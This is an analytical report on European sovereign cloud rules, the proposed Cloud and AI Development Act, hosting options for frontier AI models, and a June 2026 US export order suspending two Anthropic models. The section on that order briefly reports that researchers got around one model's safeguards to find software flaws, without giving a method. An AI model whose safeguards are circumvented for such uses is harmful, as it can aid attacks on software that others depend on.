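|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a non-EU country or company | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, unless the country is "associated" | Barred |
| Staff | No rule on location | In the EU | In the EU, and EU citizens | Same as level 3 |
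| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, under controls | Only from inside the EU | Also only by EU residents and firms free of non-EU control | Same as level 3 |
| Non-EU software | Allowed | Allowed with code audits and a migration plan | Same as level 2 | Only if no non-EU party effectively controls its development |
| Cybersecurity | State of the art | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

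At every level, the provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and its customers' data there, including the technical data that a service collects about its own use. At levels 1 to 3, the public body can explicitly ask for data, and at level 1 also infrastructure, to be located elsewhere. At level 4, it cannot make this exception for data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive. The certificates would come from national schemes until the EU scheme, EUCS, is finished, and then from EUCS.

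Level 1 keeps data and machines in Europe but doesn't stop a US parent from obeying a US warrant. Its only condition aimed at foreign governments excludes providers controlled by a country that has laws on reporting software flaws to the state. The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act also targets such laws.

Protection from foreign orders begins at level 2. A provider with a non-EU owner must show that it has taken the legal, technical and organisational measures needed to prevent the owner or its government from accessing customers' data or disrupting the service. It must also ensure that the owner can't make it apply foreign sanctions, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law. Under this last condition, US sanctions alone should not have caused the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to lose his mailbox if the court had used a level 2 service.

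The software rules at levels 2 and 3 address the risk of losing updates. The provider must list all the software in its service, block any remote function that a supplier could use to tamper with it, and have a written plan for moving to other software if the supplier fails or a foreign government intervenes. Auditors should ask for tests of the replacement, which may be a simpler program that keeps only the essential functions running. CADA is stricter here than SecNumCloud, which requires operational autonomy but not replacement software.

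CADA excludes hardware, whereas SEAL includes it, so CADA's level 4 is easier to reach than SEAL-4, though still difficult. Much of the cloud industry depends on open-source projects led by US companies and foundations. The number of European providers that could reach level 4 would depend on whether such projects count as under foreign "effective control", even though anyone may copy the code and develop it independently.

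### Who would assess the providers

For level 1, providers would assess themselves, publish a statement that they meet the criteria, and send it with the evidence to the authority in the member state where they have their main establishment. Small and medium-sized providers would not have to wait for that authority, because their statements would count automatically across the EU.

For levels 2 to 4, the provider hires and pays an independent auditor, as under SecNumCloud. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the provider other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. A national authority then has 60 days to examine the report, and the other member states have another 60 days to object. If the authority wants to go ahead despite an objection, the objecting state can refer the dispute to the Commission, whose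 decision is binding. An auditor must review the service every year.

CADA sets only general conditions on auditors' expertise and independence, which the Commission may make more detailed later. Unlike SecNumCloud, it has no list of approved auditors, so a provider could look for a lenient auditor. A provider could also set up its European headquarters in a country with a lenient authority, since only that country can enforce the rules against it. The main protection against both is the right of other states to object.

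A provider that breaks the rules would face penalties set by the member state, and its customers could claim compensation for their losses. This improves on most of the US companies' pledges. But a US company that received an order from Washington might decide that a European fine was a lighter penalty than the one for disobeying the order.

### Which public bodies would need which level

Each member state would have one year from the Act's entry into force to review its public sector's cloud use, and would have to repeat the review every two years. It would first identify the activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order". These can be in national security, defence, border control, justice and policing, or in any sector that NIS2 covers, such as health or energy. The state would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data is and what harm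 foreign access or an interruption could do. All other public bodies would use level 1.

The hospital in Lyon, which article 31 of the French law probably doesn't cover, could come under these rules. If France decided that hospitals' patient records contribute to public order and need level 3, the hospital could no longer choose an American-owned cloud for them. If France decided otherwise, the hospital could keep its records with any US company that met level 1. The Commission would write the method for these assessments and could impose a different level if it found a state's choice inappropriate.

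A body whose current service does not meet the requirements would have to move within a "reasonable transition period" of at most 12 months. That should be enough for a small office that rents a few virtual machines, but it looks too short for larger bodies. Even Alice & Bob, with about 15 internal services, expects to take well over a year to evaluate S3NS and move there.

The Act's other deadlines make it even harder. Member states have a year to name the authorities that recognise services, the same deadline as for the first risk assessments. If a state took the whole year, a provider applying the next day could need four months to get through the two 60-day reviews. A ministry that had to move could then have only eight months to do so after the first service was recognised.

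Public bodies may buy an unrecognised service in three situations: no recognised service or reasonable alternative exists, a similar tender in the past year brought no suitable bids, or compliance would lead to "disproportionate cost". The Commission doesn't say how much is disproportionate, so the 15 to 20% premium that S3NS charges over Google's public cloud might or might not qualify. These exemptions concern new purchases, and it is unclear whether a body could use them to avoid the 12-month deadline for leaving its existing service.

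### The exception for associated countries

Article 18 allows the Commission to name "associated" third countries. Companies under the control of such a country could apply for level 3 despite their ownership. (The annex refers to article 19, apparently by mistake.) To be named, a country must meet six conditions, and the United States would have trouble meeting several of them.

The first is a decision by the Commission that the country protects personal data adequately. The United States has one, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, but it covers only companies that have self-certified. The Commission would have to consider whether such a limited decision is enough.

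The second condition is that the country can't use its control over a provider in ways that conflict with the EU's Data Act, which restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data. Under the Act, a provider may generally comply with a foreign order only if an international agreement covers it, or if the foreign legal system requires specific, reasoned orders and lets its courts weigh European interests. The EU has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. A US criminal warrant might still be allowed because of the safeguards in the US legal system, but a directive under section 702 probably would not, because no judge rules on the individual target.

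The third condition is the hardest for Washington to meet. The country must have no measures that force a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions that aren't legitimate in Europe. The sanctions on the court's prosecutor were such a measure, and Congress would have to limit the president's sanctions powers before the United States could meet the condition.

The fourth condition is that the country does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. US export-control law lets the government restrict that supply, though American lawyers could argue that an unused power is not a measure "in place". The last two conditions are an open market for European cloud services and equal access to public contracts. The United States has a better case on these, since its market is largely open and it has signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement.

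The United States does not meet the conditions on a plain reading. But most developed countries have sanctions laws that bind their companies, so a strict reading of the third condition could exclude almost every country. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its options while preparing the Act, are more likely candidates. If the Commission read the conditions generously for them, US officials would ask for the same treatment. The member states would vote on each decision in committee, so the Commission could not grant that treatment in a trade deal on its own.

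Even then, a company from an associated country would have to pass an audit of its safeguards. The auditor should ask the company for evidence that it is unable "legally, technically and operationally" to comply with a foreign request for data, and few wholly owned subsidiaries could provide that evidence.

### Where today's services would probably fall

No provider can apply for recognition before CADA becomes law. The placements below are inferences from the draft criteria and from what companies have published about their services.

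| Service | Level it would probably reach | Main obstacle to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region of a US company | 1, perhaps after technical changes | Staff and support outside the EU |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | 1, with an arguable case for 2 | Ownership by Amazon |
| S3NS or Bleu | 2, and possibly 3 | US control of the software's development |

An ordinary cloud region run by a US company, such as Microsoft's data centres near Paris, already has European subsidiaries and machines in Europe. It could fail level 1 if its login or billing systems sent customer data to the United States. The company would then have to keep that data in Europe or get each public-sector customer to request the transfer. Level 2 would be much harder to meet because engineers outside Europe help run these regions.

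Amazon's sovereign cloud, with its EU-based staff and separate systems, meets much of level 2. But Amazon's contract allows disclosure under a binding government order and lets Amazon close the region to comply with the law. An auditor would have to decide whether a company that reserves those rights has prevented foreign access and disruption.

In the introduction to its proposal, the Commission dismisses the "tailored versions" that cloud companies have launched because they are still subject to foreign law, but its level 2 criteria explicitly allow foreign-owned services with safeguards. An auditor would probably follow the criteria, because only they are binding. Either way, Amazon cannot reach level 3 unless the United States becomes an associated country.

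Level 2 should be realistic for S3NS and Bleu once they have tested replacements for their US software. Level 3 depends on whether Google or Microsoft controls them, which in EU law means being able to exercise decisive influence over them. When the Commission cleared Bleu under merger rules, it found that Microsoft has no such influence over Bleu. The Commission also writes in a note to auditors that joint ventures with a non-EU company "can qualify for this level", apparently meaning level 3.

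Auditors must look beyond shares, though, because a very long and important supply agreement combined with structural links between the companies can also give control. S3NS may face more questions than Bleu because Google is both its supplier and a shareholder, while Bleu has only a licence from Microsoft. Thales could remove the problem by buying Google out, as its wholly owned German company shows.

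S3NS and Bleu might have to change how they work. Level 3 requires staff to be EU citizens, whereas SecNumCloud requires background checks. SecNumCloud also lets an American engineer repair a fault remotely while a French supervisor watches. At level 3, only EU residents could do this work, and any outside firm involved would have to be free of foreign control. Both companies would need people in Europe who could solve every problem without anyone from Google or Microsoft connecting to their systems.

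If this reading is right, S3NS could reach the third of CADA's four levels with the same technology that earned SEAL-2 in the Commission's tender. CADA's level 3 depends on who controls the company and its staff, and it allows foreign software if there is a plan to replace it. For SEAL-3, the Commission expects most services to be European designs, so buyers would be wrong to treat level 3 and SEAL-3 as equivalent.

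### Whether the Act would preserve the status quo

The most detailed criticism from supporters of European sovereignty is *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Warso and Irion (2026) for the think tank Open Future. They conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up European, open-source alternatives.

Their central figure is that about 70% of public-sector activities would fall at level 1, and about 30% at levels 2, 3 and 4 combined. Level 1 activities don't contribute to public order as the Commission uses the term, so nobody would have to assess how foreign access or an interruption could affect them. The Commission similarly writes, without giving a number, that most public services would not need the highest levels.

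The estimate supports their conclusion about the market. US companies could probably keep most of their public customers by adjusting their ordinary services, and could compete for level 2 with their sovereign products. But the figure counts activities, and the share of spending or sensitive data could be quite different. An Act that moved only police files, court records and hospital data to protected services would leave US companies' market share largely intact and still remove much of the risk to the state.

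Warso and Irion also fear that level 1 would become a maximum. The Commission's summary calls it a "minimum requirement", but the article says that bodies without public-order activities "shall use" services recognised at level 1, without adding "at least". If a town wanted level 3 for its social-services files, a US bidder might therefore complain that it had demanded more than the law allows. Parliament or the Council could easily solve this by inserting "at least".

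The same problem could affect France. The Commission wants one harmonised framework because different national rules fragment the market. If CADA replaced national conditions, France would have to protect its sensitive data by assigning it to level 3 or 4, and could no longer require SecNumCloud's ceilings of 24% and 39%. The proposal doesn't settle how far states could still set their own conditions.

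Several of the report's other criticisms concern gaps in the criteria. The ban on training foreign AI systems covers data generated by using the service, but doesn't explicitly cover files that customers store there. It also doesn't stop a provider from training its own AI on customers' data within the EU. Warso and Irion want providers to ask the public body for explicit permission before any such use. They would also include critical hardware in the assessment and make it normal for public bodies to use several providers, which the Commission only asks them to consider.

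They also object to the Commission's role as referee, because a foreign government could put pressure on it. They would give that role to a board of independent national authorities and require public consultation before the Commission names an associated country. Their concern about pressure is reasonable, and it also applies to a power they don't list among their main issues. The Commission could amend the criteria for all four levels by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and would have to review them at least every 18 months. A lasting trade dispute might lead it to relax level 2 without any change to the Act.

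### The charge of discrimination

Other critics consider the Act too strict. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while other stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory and worry about their access to the European market.

The charge has little force against level 1, which US companies can meet without changing their owners. It is more serious at levels 3 and 4, where a foreign-owned provider fails however well it protects its customers. The Commission can answer that foreign ownership exposes a provider to foreign orders, so an ownership rule addresses the actual danger.

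The proposal includes the Commission's legal defence of its restrictions. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order, and the Commission argues that espionage, sabotage and critical dependence threaten public order. The Commission adds that the higher levels apply only where a risk assessment justifies them, and that level 3 is open to companies from associated countries.

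This defence explains why the proposal includes the threshold that Warso and Irion want to remove. If every town had to assess all its cloud use for levels 2 to 4, the EU would find it harder to argue that each restriction was necessary for public order. Their fallback, a broad definition of the term, carries a smaller risk of the same kind. The Commission has accepted a smaller protected market in return for a stronger case at the World Trade Organization.

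Other parts of the Act weaken that case. Two of the six conditions for associated countries concern market access for European companies, which has little to do with whether a service is safe. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would also have to reward bidders for using European technology. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this criterion and says it must not decide the outcome. US companies could still cite both provisions as evidence that the Act is partly industrial policy, and the Commission states that competitiveness is one of the Act's aims.

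The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had both called for stronger digital sovereignty before the Commission acted, but those calls don't commit either of them to the four levels or to the exception for associated countries. Both must approve the Act for it to take effect, and on 18 November 2026 Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress. Even if they agreed on the present text in 2027, the first risk assessments would not be due until 2028, and some public bodies would have until 2029 to leave their current provider.

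## Frontier AI models on sovereign clouds

A hospital or ministry that moves its records to a sovereign cloud may also want an AI model to work on them. The most capable models, known as frontier models, come mostly from US companies. By late 2026 neither S3NS nor Bleu offered a leading US model from inside its own data centres. Their customers could install models that developers had published, or send data to a US company's service. In June 2026 a US government order made one such service unavailable for 18 days.

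### Training a model and running one

A language model such as Google's Gemini consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the finished weights and enough suitable processors can run the model, which means using it to answer requests, without the developer's help.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. As a rule of thumb, training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Running the model needs about two per weight for every token it reads or writes.

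Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Eight Nvidia H100 processors running at 40% of their maximum speed would need roughly 60 years to do this. The same eight could do the arithmetic for a page-long answer in a fraction of a second, though the answer would take longer in practice because the processors have to keep fetching the weights from memory.

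Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of processors for months. S3NS has mostly ordinary servers and storage, so it could not train a competitor to Gemini. It can run models and host fine-tuning, in which a customer adjusts a finished model using a small set of its own documents.

European customers depend on the company that trained the model. That company decides who else gets a copy of the weights, and if it is American, the US government can try to stop the weights from leaving the country.

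### Three forms of access

Suppose the hospital in Lyon keeps its records on S3NS and wants a model to summarise them. It could send each record over the internet to a company such as Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, and get a summary back. The hospital would have the newest model on the day of its release and would not need any AI processors. But a readable copy of each record would leave the protected zone. The SecNumCloud certificate would not cover that copy, and US authorities could obtain it with a warrant.

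With a licensed copy, the cloud operator installs the developer's weights on its own machines. If Gemini ran inside S3NS, for example, the records would stay where they are, and S3NS's staff would run the model. The developer would have to trust another company with its most valuable asset, which is probably one reason such copies are slow to arrive. The operator would still depend on the developer for new versions.

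The hospital could also use a model with open weights, which anyone can download. Mistral, a French AI company, publishes some of its models this way. The hospital or its provider would keep its own copy, and nobody could take it back. But open models generally trail the best closed ones, and the hospital would need engineers to run the system.

### What each cloud offers

| Cloud | AI models | Hardware | Who holds the weights |
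|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS | Open models that customers install; managed service for open models planned for the second half of 2026; Gemini later, no date | Nvidia H100s in groups of eight | Customer or S3NS for open models; Google for Gemini |
| Bleu | Models that customers install; Microsoft Foundry planned for 2027; Copilot later, no date | Graphics processors | Customer for its own models; Microsoft or the developer for closed ones |
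| Delos | OpenAI's models for the German public sector, planned for 2026 | 4,000 graphics processors planned | OpenAI and Microsoft, until Delos has a copy |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Bedrock, Amazon's service for ready-made models, in the launch plans | Amazon's own | Amazon or the developer for closed models |
| Other certified French clouds | Open models that customers install | Depends on the provider | Customer |

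S3NS has published the most detail. Patience reported in March 2026 that customers could run models in containers on its H100s, which he called "functional, but limited". The first parts of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI applications, were planned for the second half of the year. They included a catalogue of open models, initially without Gemini, and a service that hosts a chosen model and answers requests. ANSSI still had to approve each service.

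For now the hospital would have to set up the model itself and rent more hardware than it needs. An open model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 140 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold the weights, but S3NS rents them in groups of eight. Alice & Bob, a quantum computing company that is moving to S3NS, asked for smaller allocations for this reason. The largest open models have about a trillion weights and need two groups even at one byte per weight.

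Bleu plans to add Microsoft Foundry in 2027. Foundry includes OpenAI's models on Microsoft's public cloud, but Bleu's version may be narrower, as S3NS's first catalogue is, so ministries may not get GPT models on Bleu that year.

In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI jointly announced that they would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector on Delos from 2026. A German authority would need to know whether the model weights are stored on machines that Delos runs or Delos passes requests on to Microsoft or OpenAI, because only the first arrangement would be a licensed copy.

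LeMagIT points out that Amazon is the only one of the three hyperscalers to have kept full control of its technology in Europe. A closed model hosted in Amazon's European cloud in Brandenburg would therefore stay under Amazon's control. Bedrock's selection of models differs by region, so customers can't infer from Amazon's general catalogue which models it offers in Brandenburg.

French providers without a US technology partner offer less ready-made AI. Patience wrote that neither OVHcloud nor Scaleway had a comparable managed AI platform at SecNumCloud level, and Numspot's certificate does not cover its managed AI tools. Customers of these providers can still rent certified machines, where suitable processors are available, and install a Mistral model themselves.

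### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

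Anthropic cut off Americans because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had not ordered it to do so. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

News Times reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, but *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both reporters had seen the letter, so he most likely named the type of risk that the regulation requires but gave no supporting facts.

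Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Fortune (2026) raised a third possibility, that the order had more to do with President Trump's hostility to Anthropic than with foreigners using AI.

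Because the motive was uncertain, European customers could not tell what would end the suspension, and they had no way to end it themselves.

### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. The department can send this notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, privately and without warning.

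Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also found the scope new. The regulation on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, including those with no evident connection to the danger the regulation describes, such as a hospital in Lyon.

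The harder legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply has received an export, since the user never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a "release" of the technology is a considerable stretch, because the department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support that view. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power.

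The department's best reply would probably be that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights. It can do this through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training a new model on the answers. But the export rules' treatment of ordinary software undermines this argument. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from them with much effort.

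The US government would have a much better case for requiring a licence if a developer sent S3NS a licensed copy of a model's weights than when customers only type questions into the model. The developer would be giving the technology itself to a foreign company, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably does release technology.

Four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no review by other departments and said none was required. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.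 The department's reading of the law therefore still stands, though no judge has approved it.

### Who got access back, and when

The order's terms treated foreign users differently from Americans, but both groups lost and regained access to Fable 5 at the same time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, though customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited slightly longer.

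Access to Mythos 5 returned unevenly. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Although the formal controls had ended by 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners with the government that day.

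OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners that the government had approved. This delayed European customers' access to a new model rather than cutting off a service they already used. Delays may turn out to be more common than cutoffs, since they disrupt fewer existing users and attract less protest. A delay of several weeks could still matter to a company that defends hospitals against hackers if the attackers have comparable tools.

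### What European customers lost

European customers lost Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. Hardly anyone can have built an essential service on it by then, and Anthropic's previous best general model, Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The suspension was therefore a fairly mild test. A similar order against a model in use for a year would do far more damage.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model might face interruptions. EGDF, the federation of European games developers, complained that studios had to adapt overnight after losing tools for prototyping, translation and testing. The loss of Mythos 5 was probably more serious for the few who had it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that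 the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, though the damage is hard to measure.

The political reaction was larger than the practical loss. The European Commission presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, and within two weeks it was commenting on a US order that seemed to prove its point. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the suspension another step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services. Szczepanski's *Fable 5* (2026) argued that Europe had plenty of plans and speeches about sovereignty but lacked the technology to be independent of US decisions.

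A law firm's article on Mondaq (2026) described the cut-off as exactly the risk that the package, including the Cloud and AI Development Act, was meant to reduce. That is true of the dependence in general, but a sovereign cloud does not keep a model available if the model runs elsewhere. If the hospital in Lyon had kept its records on S3NS and called Fable 5 from there, the records would have stayed available but the summaries would have stopped on 12 June.

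### Which form of access would have kept working

The events of June directly tested only one form, calling an outside model, and it failed. Neither the location of the customer's own servers nor the choice of reseller made a difference. A customer could limit the damage by having a second model ready. Switching to Opus 4.8 would have been enough this time, but Kessler told Congress that other developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models too, so a second model from another US company would be only a partial safeguard.

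If Lutnick's order had named a Google model that S3NS had already installed under license, S3NS's copy would probably have kept running. Google could not have switched it off, because S3NS's staff would have been running it. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, so a letter to Google would not by itself have obliged S3NS to do anything.

S3NS would be in a weaker position legally than technically. Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If giving someone access to a model counts as a transfer, the US government could argue that S3NS needed a licence for each new customer. It could send S3NS a letter directly and, if S3NS ignored it, put the company on the US export blacklist, which would threaten its supply of Google updates and Nvidia processors. The licence might also require S3NS to stop offering the model if US law changed.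 It is doubtful that a French company would resist all this for one model, but such a dispute would take well over 18 days.

S3NS would also not yet have been offering a licensed copy of Fable 5 on 12 June. It expects to need a month for each new service, so a model released on 9 June would have reached its customers in July at the earliest. Until then, they would have been using its predecessor, which the order did not cover. The delay that normally annoys customers would have protected them from a sudden withdrawal. If the order had lasted, though, the new weights might never have arrived.

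Open-weight models would have kept working, and customers would not have needed a legal argument to keep using them. The order named two closed models, and nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. US export rules also exempt published software, which should cover published weights. A future administration could try to stop US developers from publishing new weights, but European customers would keep the ones they had, and developers in France and China would continue to publish theirs.

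Moving to an open model means losing some capability, depending on the task. Moonshot publishes the weights of its main Kimi models, and in Anthropic's tests Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that had led to the order against Fable 5. A European security team using an open model would have lost nothing on that narrow task, but would have been worse off without Mythos 5 for harder work. A ministry might also hesitate to use a Chinese model such as Kimi for sensitive tasks, even on its own machines.

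An open model on certified machines is the safest choice available today for the hospital's summaries, if the model is good enough and somebody can maintain it. The hospital could still use an outside frontier model for work that involves no patient data and can wait a few weeks.

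## What bound the companies, and how Washington pushed back

The European conditions on US cloud companies differ most in who decides whether a company has met them. The last column of the table shows which of four risks remain: compelled access to data, a shutdown on US orders, the loss of updates, and lock-in.

| Case | Who set the condition | What the US company gains | What the provider must show, and to whom | Penalty for failure | Risks that remain |
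|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS (Google's software) | ANSSI; French law for state data | Income from customers with sensitive data | Ownership, access and operation, to approved evaluators and ANSSI | Loss of the certificate; customers can cancel | Updates, lock-in |
| Bleu (Microsoft's software) | Same as for S3NS | Income; sensitive offices keep Microsoft 365 | Same as for S3NS; apparently no decision by 1 December 2026 | No certificate, so no article 31 data | Updates, lock-in; ANSSI has yet to confirm the separation |
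| Microsoft's pledges | Microsoft | Existing customers stay | Little so far; outside audit planned | Contract claims by some customers; bad publicity | All four; customer-held keys reduce access |
| Google Data Boundary | Google | Existing customers stay | Location and keys, which customers control | Contract claims; bad publicity | Shutdown, updates, lock-in |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | New customers, without giving up control | Amazon's own framework, to auditors it hires | Contract claims; bad publicity | All four, to a lesser degree |
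| EUCS "high+" (dropped) | ENISA, in draft | Top grade across the EU | EU base and control, to evaluators | No top grade | Never in force |
| Commission tender | European Commission | For Google, a supplier's share through S3NS | Eight objectives, to Commission staff | Rejection of the bid | At SEAL-2, updates and lock-in |
| CADA (proposed) | EU, if it becomes law | Public contracts | Level 1: own statement; levels 2 to 4: auditor and national authority | National penalties; compensation | Level 1: all four; levels 2 and 3: mainly updates and lock-in |

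### Why Google and Microsoft licensed their software and Amazon didn't

The companies' motives have to be inferred, mostly from dates and contract terms. The dates suggest that Google and Microsoft were preparing for a rule they expected. The partnerships behind Bleu and S3NS both date from 2021, soon after the French government presented its cloud strategy. At that time, the ownership ceilings were still a draft, and article 31 was more than two years away.

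The market the companies stood to lose also looked larger than it has so far proved to be. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank that opposes the French rules, warned that the rules would shut foreign companies out of government agencies and more than 600 firms running "vital" and "essential" services. France was also pressing for an EU-wide version. In 2025, public bodies ordered €84 million through the state's catalogue, which is very little by comparison.

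Microsoft had the most to lose, because so many offices run on its programs. A ministry that had to leave Microsoft's public cloud could have moved its email and documents to a competitor for good. Bleu lets the ministry keep using Microsoft's programs, so Microsoft still earns the licence income. The contract reserves Bleu for critical operators, which suggests that Microsoft gave up direct control only over customers it expected to lose anyway.

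Google is the smallest of the three worldwide, so it had fewer customers to protect and more to gain from being the first to get a certificate.

Amazon, the market leader, had no office suite as important to protect. Licensing would have meant letting another company run its platform, after an engineering effort like the one that occupied thousands of people at Google. Amazon had an alternative, because Germany's cybersecurity agency was willing to help design a cloud that Amazon would own. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament accused Germany of trying to impose that cloud on the rest of Europe, in direct opposition to SecNumCloud. This was an exaggeration, since the agency's support does not oblige anyone to buy the cloud. But that support did help Amazon sell a sovereign cloud in Europe without meeting the French conditions.

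By refusing, Amazon gave up hosting the French state's most sensitive data and perhaps lost some French companies as customers. It plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in its European cloud, over 90 times the value of the catalogue's orders for 2025. When one country sets a condition for part of its public sector, a company can ignore it without great loss.

### Purchases and promises

A French ministry bound by article 31 can't accept a promise in place of the certificate. Google therefore had to accept terms it would hardly have chosen, such as letting another company inspect its updates and owning a minority of S3NS without a vote in how it is run. ANSSI could refuse the certificate if any of these terms was missing.

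The critics who prompted the pledges of 2025 had no comparable decision to withhold, so Microsoft and Amazon could choose their own responses. Both chose measures that left their ownership and control intact, and that they could revise with little consequence. Amazon narrowed its promise on access to source code before its cloud opened and suffered no evident penalty, whereas S3NS must formally notify its customers of any change that could affect its compliance.

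The certificate drew its force from other buyers as well as the state. ITIF (2025) describes it as increasingly influential in health, energy, finance and transport, and S3NS's customer list supports this. An insurer with no legal duty to buy certified services can still use ANSSI's work to choose a provider. The French state therefore had more influence over the companies than its spending alone would have given it. This is a good reason to prefer a public certificate to conditions in individual contracts.

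Promises are still useful where no state certificate is available. Microsoft's commitment to fight suspension orders in court covers its ordinary public cloud, which could never pass SecNumCloud, and the commitment was available to governments within months.

### Whether customer demand would have been enough

There is decent evidence that customer demand might have led the companies to build these products even without government conditions. Amazon announced its European cloud in 2023, although no law required it. Most of S3NS's early customers were private companies that paid its premium voluntarily. Google was already developing isolated systems for defence customers, including the US government.

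The form of the products, however, suggests that customer demand alone did not shape them. Techzine attributes the success of US clouds to their availability, scalability, simplicity and, in the right circumstances, price. Customers who chose a cloud for those reasons had little cause to ask for S3NS, a separate French company with 27 services instead of Google's full range. The ownership of S3NS and its quarantine for updates also follow ANSSI's clauses closely. Amazon, which faced many of the same European customers, produced a separate cloud with European staff but kept ownership of it and control of the software. Demand alone would probably have produced something similar to Amazon's version.

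Delos is a partial exception, because no German certificate imposes France's limits on ownership. But SAP built it for the German public sector, so the intended customer was again a government.

Three US companies are too few to prove any of this. But customers' fears would probably have led to some kind of sovereign cloud even without state conditions, and the prospect of those conditions probably led Google and Microsoft to let European companies control one.

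### What the US Trade Representative objects to

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts US trade policy, publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers. It sent the latest edition to President Trump and Congress on 31 March 2026 (USTR, 2026). Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, reviewed the list's coverage of cloud computing country by country in *The Global Battle for Data Control*.

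USTR objects that France's SecNumCloud requires providers handling sensitive government data to be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU laws. The 61% figure follows from the 39% cap on non-EU shareholders. USTR adds that the French circular of May 2023 could also keep foreign suppliers from serving public authorities.

USTR also expects the EU-wide certificate, EUCS, to become mandatory for parts of the public sector, and notes that France has pushed for stricter sovereignty requirements in it. ENISA had removed those requirements from its draft two years before USTR complained, so the complaint was about what France might still achieve.

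The previous year's edition did not use the term "sovereign cloud". Geist counts roughly 50% more references to cloud and data localisation in the new one, which covers more than 30 countries. He criticises USTR for listing a Canadian plan to protect government data alongside Turkey's ban on cloud computing in the public sector, as if the two were the same kind of measure. He also notes that USTR never mentions the CLOUD Act, which is the reason for many of the foreign rules. Geist sympathises with the Canadian plan, but he is right about the CLOUD Act, and omitting it makes the rules look more arbitrary than they are.

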